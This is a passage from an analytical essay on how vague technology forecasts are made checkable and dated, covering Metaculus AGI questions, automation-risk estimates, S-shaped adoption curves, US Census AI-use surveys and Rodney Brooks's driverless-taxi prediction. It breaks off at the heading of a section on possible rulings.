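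In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Adversarial judges look for questions that will expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a question about which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the SAT is an American university entrance exam. Both forecasting questions also require the system to be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on a test question. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs.

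A demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers can be enough to resolve either question. If there is a dispute over the weak question, its author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. A similar vote is a third way to resolve the strong question. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later. Relying on developers' statements is convenient, but it gives people with a stake in the outcome a large say in the date recorded for AGI's arrival.

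*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post, reconstructs the format of the old Loebner Prize finals from archived pages. Four judges each spent four rounds of 25 minutes questioning one program and one human, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The contest ran once more in 2019, in a format without judges, and then stopped. Metaculus opened a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, in September 2021 and resolved it as "ambiguous" about a month later, presumably because the prize no longer existed.

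Even the original contest was a noisy measure. According to the post, a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If four judges guess independently at random, at least two will be fooled about 69% of the time, so a program indistinguishable from a person would miss the silver medal in almost a third of contests. The word "reliably" in the criterion suggests repeated tests, but nobody has specified how many.

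Other criteria no longer distinguish between systems or have become hard to verify. Current language models do well on Winograd-style questions and school mathematics. But the SAT criterion also limits the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, and developers seldom disclose what they trained on, so a human grader might never find out whether a model qualified, even though the clairvoyant would know. The strong question uses the Hendrycks set, usually called MMLU, which has errors in its answer key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports problems with 57% of the virology questions examined. A system has to score 75% on every subject, so errors in the key could make it fail even if its answers were correct.

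People who have read the criteria still disagree about which ones have yet to be met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick argued in February 2026 that earlier models had met three of the four weak criteria, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test. The 2023 post described that test as the hardest of the four, because a judge can aim at any weakness, and Metaculus administrators have said they interpret it as an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges. In a discussion of *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one reader accepted that a machine had passed on Turing's own terms, with five minutes of questioning, but still found Metaculus's stricter version useful. Mollick's count depends on treating an easier test as equivalent to the silver prize.

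A system could meet the criteria without having "general intelligence", or have it and still fail. All eight tasks are fairly short, so a system might complete them and still be unable to run a project for a month. A very capable system might also fail because it doesn't seem human. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the bronze prize in 2018, pointed out that stating the exact population of Norway would give a program away, since most people don't know it. To avoid this, an AI company would have to train its model to hide what it knows, which few customers want.

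Looser criteria would bring the question closer to what people care about but would be harder to apply. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and one trader who wanted to bet refused those terms, saying the experts would be biased. Some traders think even the strong Metaculus question is too easy. In April 2026, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% for yes, but so few people had bet on it that the figure is weak evidence.

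Both Metaculus questions were still open in autumn 2026. About 1,800 people had forecast the weak one, with a median date of 3 September 2027 and half the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. About 1,900 had forecast the strong one, with a median date of 8 November 2030 and half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the weak median was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026. That month passed without a resolution, but this doesn't clearly show that the forecast was wrong, because a median date leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. In August 2025 the median was April 2027 in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and July 2032 in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI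 system be devised, tested* (2020). Over the following year or so, the weak median moved about four months later, while the strong one moved about twenty months earlier. Perhaps forecasters expect faster progress in AI but doubt that anyone will soon bother to train a system on *Montezuma's Revenge* and hold a replacement for a defunct contest. The weak median depends on both AI progress and whether someone arranges these tests, so it isn't simply a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

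### Claims about a world nobody observed

"Automation will destroy jobs" can fail the clarity test even after every word is defined. Howard's clairvoyant knows everything that happens, but counting the jobs automation destroyed also requires knowing how many there would have been without it.

Suppose a warehouse employs 1,000 people, buys robots, and employs 900 five years later. If it would otherwise have kept all 1,000, the robots eliminated 100 jobs. If it would have grown to 1,200, they eliminated 300. If it would have lost business to a rival and shrunk to 800, they saved 100. The payroll records are the same in all three cases. A checker can use them to check a forecast that the warehouse will employ fewer than 950 people, but has to estimate the effect of the robots, for example by comparing the warehouse with similar ones that didn't buy any. The forecaster and the checker should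 agree on the comparison beforehand, because different comparisons will give different answers.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, produced the best-known number in this debate when it estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, judging whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks in the job given enough data. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine features of the work, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Telemarketers got 99%, and Frey and Osborne classed every occupation above 70% as high risk.

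The 47% is the share of workers whose occupations scored above a chosen threshold, and a threshold of 60% or 80% would have given a different headline figure. The paper describes these jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Counting from September 2013, that means any date from 2023 to 2033, and "perhaps" allows for later dates. The labels add to the confusion because the researchers based them on the equipment available in 2013, while the conclusion is about the future.

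Newspapers and consultants often turned the figure into a forecast that machines would take nearly half of all jobs within twenty years. Frey and Osborne replied in 2018 that they had estimated how far automation could reach and had not predicted mass unemployment. The text supports them, since they wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Rising employment after 2013 therefore doesn't refute them, just as human employment in 1980 didn't refute Simon's forecast about "any work". But the paper shares the main weakness of Simon's forecast, since it gave no criteria that a grader could use in 2033 to decide whether a machine can do a job.

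Later studies tested parts of the claim. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of whole occupations and put the US share at high risk at 9%. People with the same job title often do different things, and many do some work that is hard to automate. This is a good reason to doubt the 47%, but the 9% is a rival estimate, and the researchers didn't check either number against what happened.

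Coelli and Borland (2019) tested whether the 2013 scores helped to explain which US occupations grew or shrank between 2013 and 2018, and found that the scores added nothing to older measures of how routine a job is. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), at the OECD, used a different measure of risk and found that employment in 21 countries grew by about 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019. These results help to show whether risk scores rank occupations usefully, but they can't test the 47% estimate, because employment in an automatable occupation can still grow if employers don't buy the machines or if cheaper services attract more customers. A direct test would be to take a random sample of the 702 occupations and try to have machines do the work.

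### Letting language models write and resolve questions

Turning loose claims into questions and looking up the answers both take time, so researchers have begun to automate these steps. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch describe the most detailed test, which they ran on their own system.

Their system starts from a news article or a company revenue forecast. One language-model agent with web access proposes loose questions, and another adds exact criteria. Other agents then check whether each question is worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. In autumn 2025 the system turned 2,500 starting texts into 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. Almost nine in ten questions were removed, even though an agent had already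 added exact criteria to each one.

To resolve the questions in January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 resolved the 131 questions on which they disagreed. A human forecaster then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the system had made four errors. Two answers were reversed, and two questions should have been voided because the specified data didn't exist. After a small statistical correction for the sample size, Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. For the full set, that means about 73 wrong resolutions, though the number could be anywhere from 24 to 147. About 71% of the questions resolved "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have looked right most of the time.

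They estimate that 3.9% of the questions were void, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The comparison somewhat favors the system, because its questions all resolved within about three months, while Metaculus questions can run for years, which gives sources more time to disappear. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 12 of them, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and called another 25 trivial or uninteresting.

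The resolver did worst when it had to confirm that something obscure hadn't happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of it and answered incorrectly, because the answer was in a database they would have had to search. Another question was whether a US government web page had listed certain grants by the end of December. Gemini checked the January version of the page and relied on its "last updated" date. Opus 4.5 either found that it couldn't verify the answer or, with a different prompt, found archived copies from the right weeks. Agreement among copies of one model gives limited protection against such mistakes, because the copies tend to make the same ones. On their own, the three Gemini agents would not have declared any question void.

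The system still saves a lot of time. The human forecaster needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, the whole set would take about 325 hours. But most of these questions concerned events that leave an official record within weeks, such as court rulings, drug approvals and economic statistics. An old prediction about household robots can't be checked against such a record, and Bosse and colleagues didn't test whether their system could choose a fair meaning for someone else's vague sentence.

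## Choosing a date for a change that spreads gradually

The year household robots become "common" depends on whether the word means that 10% or 50% of homes have one. The faster the robots spread, the closer together those two years will be.

Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology among its possible users. The usual way to date it is to choose a level of adoption, such as 10% or 50% of possible users, and find the threshold date when adoption reached that level. That date may be the wrong one for checking a forecast if the forecaster meant a working prototype or an effect on jobs.

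### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off, so a graph of it looks like a stretched letter S. One simple explanation is that people take up a technology after seeing others use it. At the start there are few users to learn from, and near the end there are few people left to persuade. If the number of new users each year is proportional to both the share who have the technology and the share who don't, the result is a logistic curve:

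share(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the year, t₀ is the year when adoption reaches half the possible users, k sets how steep the curve is, and exp is the exponential function.

Suppose the share of homes with a robot follows this curve, with k = 0.22 and t₀ = 2035. In 2025, ten years before t₀, the exponent is 0.22 × 10 = 2.2. The exponential of 2.2 is about 9, so the share is about 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The same calculation gives 25% in 2030, 50% in 2035 and 90% in 2045. A forecast that robots would be "common by 2030" therefore comes true five years early if "common" means 10% of homes, but five years late if it means 50%.

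Solving the formula for the date when the share reaches a level p gives t₀ + ln(p / (1 − p)) / k. The 10% and 50% dates are therefore about 2.2 / k years apart, which is ten years when k = 0.22, five years when k = 0.44, and about five months when k = 5. A checker who knows roughly how steep the curve is can estimate how much the date depends on the meaning of a vague word like "common". If the change is fast enough, the difference is too small for most people to argue about.

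Researchers who date a change by a threshold also have to choose the threshold. In a 1957 study of hybrid corn, the economist Zvi Griliches dated its arrival in each part of the United States to the year it reached 10% of the acreage it would eventually cover. He took 10% as a sign that the seed was past the experimental stage and on sale in quantity. That threshold suits the question of when farmers could get the seed, but someone asking when it changed farming would want a higher one.

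Not every technology reaches everyone, so Griliches measured the 10% against the acreage that hybrid corn eventually covered. The formula above assumes that the technology will reach everyone, and early figures seldom show whether that is right. The curve in the robot example passes through 1.2% in 2015 and 3.6% in 2020. Another S-shaped curve passes through the same two points but levels off at 30% of homes. In 2025 the two curves are at 10% and 9%, a difference that a survey of 2,000 homes couldn't reliably detect. By 2035 they are at 50% and 24%, and the second curve has no 50% date.

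### Prototype, product, wide use, effect

A threshold date assumes that everyone agrees to measure use, but someone who says that a robot "arrived" in a certain year may mean that a laboratory demonstrated it, a company put it on sale, many people used it, or it changed the economy. A dated paper or video can show when the demonstration took place, and a first delivery to a paying customer can show when the product went on sale. Wide use needs a survey and a threshold, and an effect on the economy also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the robot, as in the warehouse example.

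In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks, the roboticist with the yearly scorecard, blames many bad predictions on people jumping between stages of a technology's development. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware. He thinks a technology needs more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale to reshape the economy.

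His remaining time scale is hype, which can run its course in a year or two. He says that no San Francisco bus carried an advertisement for "AI agents" in mid-2025, and that by August 2026 it was hard to find an AI advertisement on a bus that was about anything else. Hype matters for dating, even though it isn't a stage of the technology, because a checker who treats press coverage as evidence of use will pick a date that is too early.

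Brooks supports his figures with cases he knows well. Researchers published the first computational model of neurons in 1943, and neural networks overtook other methods of labelling images in 2012. At a conference in 1985, he and two French researchers independently presented the idea behind a technique that lets a robot map its surroundings while working out where it is. The technique took about thirty years to start becoming practical, as Brooks recalls in *Deployment at scale takes decades*. His hardware example is self-driving cars. He first saw them in a talk in 1987, and they were still a tiny share of San Francisco's traffic when he rode in a Waymo taxi in 2026.

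These cases show that long lags are common, but they don't establish how long the lags are. Brooks picked the examples himself, and the length of each lag depends on the start and end dates he chose. For Linux, the free operating system begun in 1991, he chose 2012 as the end date because Microsoft adopted it then. Microsoft sold the main competing system, so it was likely to be among the last to adopt Linux. A threshold based on the share of servers running Linux would give an earlier date. His time scales are more useful as a warning against treating a demonstration as a deployment than as a formula for predicting dates.

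### Electric motors and factory robots

The best-known study of such a lag is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison's companies opened their first central power stations in 1882. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share did not reach half until around 1920. Fitting a logistic curve to those two figures gives a k of about 0.14, so the climb from 10% to 90% would take roughly thirty years.

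Factory owners were slow to switch to electric motors because most of the gain required rebuilding the factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft saved some fuel but gained little else. Most of the gain came from giving each machine its own motor, which allowed builders to put up lighter, single-storey factories and managers to arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners wanted to rebuild while the old factory was still profitable. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David credited the spread of motors with about half of the acceleration.

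A forecast made in 1882 that electricity would "transform the factory by 1900" can be scored in several ways. Electric motors were on sale and running some machines well before 1900, but they didn't supply half the power until about 1920, and productivity jumped in the decade after that. The forecast was right if "transform" means that the product was available, about twenty years too early if it means wide use, and earlier still if it means the effect on productivity, which is the most natural reading.

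Industrial robots have spread over an even longer period. General Motors put the first one to work in 1961. In 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 new robots, 11% more than the year before, and the number in operation rose 9% to 5 million. It would be hard to tell from those totals when robots became common, because a count of robots has no natural maximum, and so no obvious 10% or 50% mark.

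The number of robots per worker is closer to a share. Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, gives 2024 figures of 267 robots per 10,000 employees in Western Europe, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. A checker who set the threshold at 200 would say that robots had become common in Western Europe and only just in North America, but not in Asia. Yet Asia accounted for 74% of the robots installed that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), so ranking the regions by new robots would almost reverse the order.

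The date also depends on how robots are defined. The federation counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it is a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that can move along at least three axes and operates under automatic control. It counts a cart that carries shelves around a warehouse in a separate report on service robots. Shipments of service robots for professional use rose by 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000. A forecast about "robots in industry" could come true years earlier if the grader adds the counts from both reports.

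The robot figures also show how difficult it is to tell where a technology is on the S-curve. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier but 2% below the record of 2022. In September 2025 there was some reason to think that installations had reached the top of the curve, but a year later the figures showed the highest total yet.

### Looking for a break: the Industrial Revolution

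The Industrial Revolution is harder to date, because economic historians have no list of users and no agreed threshold. They often look for a break, a year when a series such as industrial output starts growing at a different rate. The researcher plots the logarithm of output, so that steady growth appears as a straight line. For every possible break year, a computer fits one line to the data before it and another to the data after it, and the researcher keeps the year with the smallest total error. The researcher then tests whether the bend is bigger than chance would produce. The test has to allow for the search, because anyone who tries a hundred years will find one that seems to fit.

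The answers differ partly because historians have had to reconstruct the series. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British national output grew by about 0.7% a year from 1760 to 1780, 2.1% from 1780 to 1801 and 3.1% from 1801 to 1831. Growth appears to speed up sharply in the 1780s on those figures. In 1985 N. F. R. Crafts put growth in the same periods at 0.7%, 1.3% and 2.0%, a more gradual rise. He gave less weight to cotton and iron, which were growing very quickly, because they had been a smaller part of the economy than the earlier estimates implied.

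The date chosen for a gradual change also depends on which data series is used and when it starts. In 1994, David Greasley and Les Oxley used an index of industrial production beginning in 1700 to argue that 1780 to 1851 was a distinct period. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 and found that it began to grow around 1600 and sped up around 1810. Greasley and Oxley could not have found a break in 1600, because their data began a century later. Both results could be right, since productivity could have started to improve long before industrial output began to grow quickly.

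The statement "the Industrial Revolution began in 1780" applies only to a particular data series. A forecast that AI will cause "a new industrial revolution" by some year has the same problem, and people living through a change in trend can't easily see it. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on AI and economic change, notes that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3% and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. People at the start could not have observed how long it would last.

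The same method applied to AI can find a break in a smooth curve, so it helps to check for this first. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two lines to the US Census Bureau's figures on the share of businesses using AI, and found that the rise steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. But an S-curve steepens in its early years without any event to cause it. A logistic curve from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025, roughly where the Census series started and ended, would average about 2.3 points a year before Poleg's break and 3.7 after it. The measured change is sharper, so something may have happened in 2024, but a good part of the apparent break is the curve's normal steepening. Poleg describes the break date as exploratory, which seems right.

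### How a change of question moved the date

Those Census figures stop in October 2025 because the bureau then changed its question. Since September 2023, its Business Trends and Outlook Survey had asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau changed this to "in any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025, up from about 10% under the old question.

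The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that firms' reported use of AI nearly doubled in a few weeks because the new question picked up uses that the old one had left out, in areas such as marketing, administration and finance. In the European Union, only about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production, so a question about production misses most of them. The St. Louis Fed also notes that several early papers took the low American figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

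Suppose someone had forecast that 10% of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2024. Under the old question, the share was about 6% at that point and didn't reach 10% until late 2025, so the forecast was wrong. Nobody asked the broader question in 2024, but Allen's figures imply that the old measure was about 5.7% that September. If the broader measure was already 1.8 times as high, as it was in late 2025, it reached 10% around that time and the forecast was right. The ratio may have been different in 2024, since the jump varied widely between industries (47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing). Still, the wording seems to move the threshold date by about a year.

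Other choices move it much further. The table gives several measures of AI use in the United States in late 2025, most of them from Allen's comparison of three surveys. The employee-weighted figure comes from the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

| What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| Workers using generative AI at work daily | 12% |
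| Firms using AI in any business function | about 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI at work at all | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI, according to executives | 78% |

A forecast that "half of American business will use AI by 2025" came true on the last two measures and failed on the other five. The surveys can all be right and still differ this way, because most American firms are tiny and large firms use AI more. Counting firms therefore gives a lower figure than counting the people who work in them. Allen recommends choosing the survey according to the question. For a forecast about business, a grader would have to know whether the forecaster meant the typical firm or the typical employee.

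The bureau has since changed the wording again, after an executive order renamed AI within the US government. From 19 October 2026, the survey asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the earlier name was AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first results, the share of firms answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. But among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so a grader relying on the headline figure would record a small fall in AI use that may not have happened.

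Wide use of AI is also weak evidence of economic effects. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the survey's supplement for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 69% of their firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. These are managers' impressions, which could miss a small effect. But by early 2026, someone checking a forecast could date the spread of AI through American firms and had no comparable evidence for dating its effect on jobs.

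### The case against assuming gradual change

Electric motors and factory robots may be poor guides to AI. Historians study electrification partly because it was slow, while some changes in AI have been so fast that the choice of threshold hardly affects the date assigned to them.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On a logistic curve through those two scores, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about nine months. The same rise took about thirty years for electricity in factories.

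The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in the hardest tier. The errors would have lowered the 2025 score if they caused correct answers to be marked wrong. If 42% of the hardest problems were faulty in this way, and models had solved them as often as the others, the corrected 2025 score would be about 9% instead of 5%. So the correction probably explains very little of the rise.

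But people who expect gradual change can accept the FrontierMath result. Like a laboratory demonstration, it shows a change in what a model can do on a test, and they expect the later stages to be slow. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that before AI affects the economy, companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and laws and norms have to adapt. This is David's argument about rebuilding factories, applied to offices. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that AI systems have to learn many tasks by doing them inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences. He predicted in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, that the effects outside AI companies would be gradual whatever happened inside them.

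Cotra worries that AI companies will use their systems mainly to speed up AI research, while outsiders see little change. The companies might then release a system that had learned from simulations and from tasks inside the company, and was already flexible and reliable enough to do most work. Product development, training and adoption could all go faster if the AI did much of the work of fitting itself into a business. She thought there was a good chance that this would take only a few years. *AGI is not a milestone* allows that AI might come to improve itself without limit, which could bring some sudden effects, but it still expects widespread use to take longer.

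Part of the disagreement between Cotra and Narayanan is about thresholds. Cotra pointed out that automating every job will take a long time, because the most cautious employers and the most heavily regulated professions will hold out. She was asking when the first drastic consequences would appear, perhaps from illegal uses that no regulator can slow down. If 2% of possible users caused a catastrophe in 2030 and half of offices adopted AI by 2045, that would fit both her fears about the early date and Narayanan's expectations about the later one.

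Brooks denies that the time scales are shrinking. When a reader suggested that generative AI might spread in ten years instead of twenty to fifty, he replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. Those mistakes are a reason for caution, but they can't prove that the lags are constant, and the Census figures give the reader some support. Under the old question, they imply a steepness, k, of about 0.5. Under the new one, the rise from about 18% in December 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026 implies almost the same k. If adoption kept following that curve, it would take about nine years to climb from 10% to 90% of firms. That is more than three times as fast as factory electricity, although trying a chatbot once in two weeks is a much smaller change for a firm than rewiring its machines. If adoption levels off early, the nine-year estimate will be far too optimistic.

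### What would separate the two views

Cotra and Narayanan agreed on several observations that would count against gradual change. Narayanan said it would be a strong point against his view if AI trained on games and other simulations handled messy, open-ended tasks well. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He would also change his mind substantially if AI companies began giving their own systems authority over wide areas of work, such as leading teams or making purchasing decisions.

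Each of these is useful because it would come before any effect showed up in economic statistics, but the terms need to be defined more precisely before anyone can check them. "Reliable enough" requires a success rate and a list of tasks, and "authority" could mean anything from approving office supplies to deciding what to train next. Narayanan doubts that the larger question can be reduced to one precise forecast. He would prefer that each side list many indicators in advance and that people then judge whose list fits better. This would again give the grader discretion, so the lists would have to be written down before the evidence arrived.

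Another test would be to measure the lags directly. Researchers could take a fixed list of tasks, such as translating contracts or answering customer calls, and record when a laboratory first showed that AI could do each one, when a product went on sale, when 10% and then 50% of the relevant firms were using it, and when output per worker changed. If change is speeding up, the gaps between these dates should be shorter for tasks that AI learned to do later, including the gap between use and effect. If reorganising the work is the main delay, faster research will bring the demonstration forward but leave the later gaps much the same. The thresholds and survey questions have to stay the same throughout, because a change of question like the Census Bureau's could look like an acceleration.

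The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average over the following three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. An actual productivity gain of 10% or more by early 2029 would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI will spread slowly over decades. A gain near 1.4% would fit that view. It would count against the prediction of a sudden jump only if supporters of that prediction had said beforehand that the jump would come by then. Someone who expects no visible effect until the change is almost complete can explain away any number of years without one, unless they name a year by which they would admit to being wrong.

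## Driverless taxis: judging a forecast after its terms have changed meaning

In the mid-2010s, carmakers and technology companies promised driverless cars within a few years. Rodney Brooks expected new technology to take much longer, and on 1 January 2018 he responded with a list of dated forecasts, *My Dated Predictions* (2018). He promised to review the list every New Year's Day until 2050.

One of Brooks's forecasts was that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032, even in a limited area. He labelled it NET 2032, for "no earlier than". Such a forecast fails if the event happens before the stated year, and nobody can confirm it until that year arrives. Brooks commented beside this one, "This is what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today."

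In January 2025, Brooks (2025) wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the driverless taxi service he had forecast, and it had arrived eight years earlier than he predicted. But he didn't concede that the forecast was wrong, because Waymo's cars can ask people in remote centres for help. A grader therefore has to decide whether a taxi with nobody at the wheel is driverless if someone far away sometimes tells it what to do.

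### What "driverless" meant when Brooks wrote it

According to Brooks, "self-driving" meant in 2018 that a car would go wherever it was told with no further human input, but by 2025 it meant only that nobody was in the driver's seat. Brooks is explaining what he meant by his own forecast seven years after making it, so his account needs checking against what he wrote before the San Francisco service existed.

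*Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) reproduces a comment from New Year's Day 2019 about a simpler taxi service. Brooks wrote that a truly driverless service has no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". In 2020 he did not count Waymo's early service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, partly because a remote safety driver watched over every ride. He had therefore ruled out remote drivers years before his forecast depended on it. But these comments don't clearly rule out someone who only responds to the car's queries. In January 2024 he went further, saying that a service with "humans in the loop" wasn't driverless.

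The copies of Brooks's table also differ slightly. The 2020 copy lists NET 2022 for the simpler service, while the 2025 and 2026 copies list NET 2021, although Brooks says he has never changed the text. The taxi forecast for 2032 is the same in all of them.

Engineers had a more exact vocabulary, set by the standards body SAE International, which grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 4, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city in good weather, and never needs a person to take over. Level 5 has no such conditions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that "self-driving" implicitly meant level 4 in 2018, and that a car that calls remote staff for help falls somewhat short of it. Waymo disagrees and cites the 2021 edition of the SAE standard, which defines remote assistance separately from remote driving.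 The 2021 edition can't establish what people meant in 2018, but it undermines the claim that any remote help disqualifies a car from level 4.

### What Waymo says its remote staff do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office published the answers in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from a driverless-truck company. Waymo answered that its agents don't watch or steer its cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to an agent, who replies with information or a suggested path, and the car decides whether to use it. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla's remote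 staff can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo told Markey that it tracks how often the cars ask for help, but it didn't give him the figure, which it called "not material" to judging the system. In January 2025, Brooks had relayed reports that staff sent instructions every one to two miles. The staffing figures allow a rough check of that rate. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, which is about 24,000 an hour, or 340 an hour for each agent. At Brooks's rate, every agent would have had to send an instruction every 11 to 21 seconds, day and night. That is hard to believe for early 2026, although the cars could have been sending questions that often if they resolved most of them alone. The rate may also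 have been higher in 2024, since Waymo says it has fallen.

The best evidence that the cars depend on people comes from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a human agent a request to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks concludes that Waymo didn't have enough people on duty. The company then paused the service and said it would change the software to act more decisively in a power cut.

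Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous suggestions. His office questions whether the cars reliably do so, citing a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car. If a car follows advice it should have rejected, the adviser has more influence over the driving at that moment than Waymo describes.

### The service at the end of 2026

Waymo has offered rides without a human driver in San Francisco since 2022 and operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The company gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In October 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could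 download the app and order a ride.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. These setbacks don't make Brooks's forecast correct, because it allowed for "a restricted geographical area" and set no safety standard for the service.

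Brooks has a better argument about the word "arbitrary". He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complained that the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely stops right at his house. He had set the standard by comparison with Uber and ordinary taxis, which usually stop at the door. Still, a service that lets passengers name almost any address and drops them half a block away is much closer to "arbitrary" than to the simpler service Brooks described, which had marked stops like those for buses.

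### Three possible rulings

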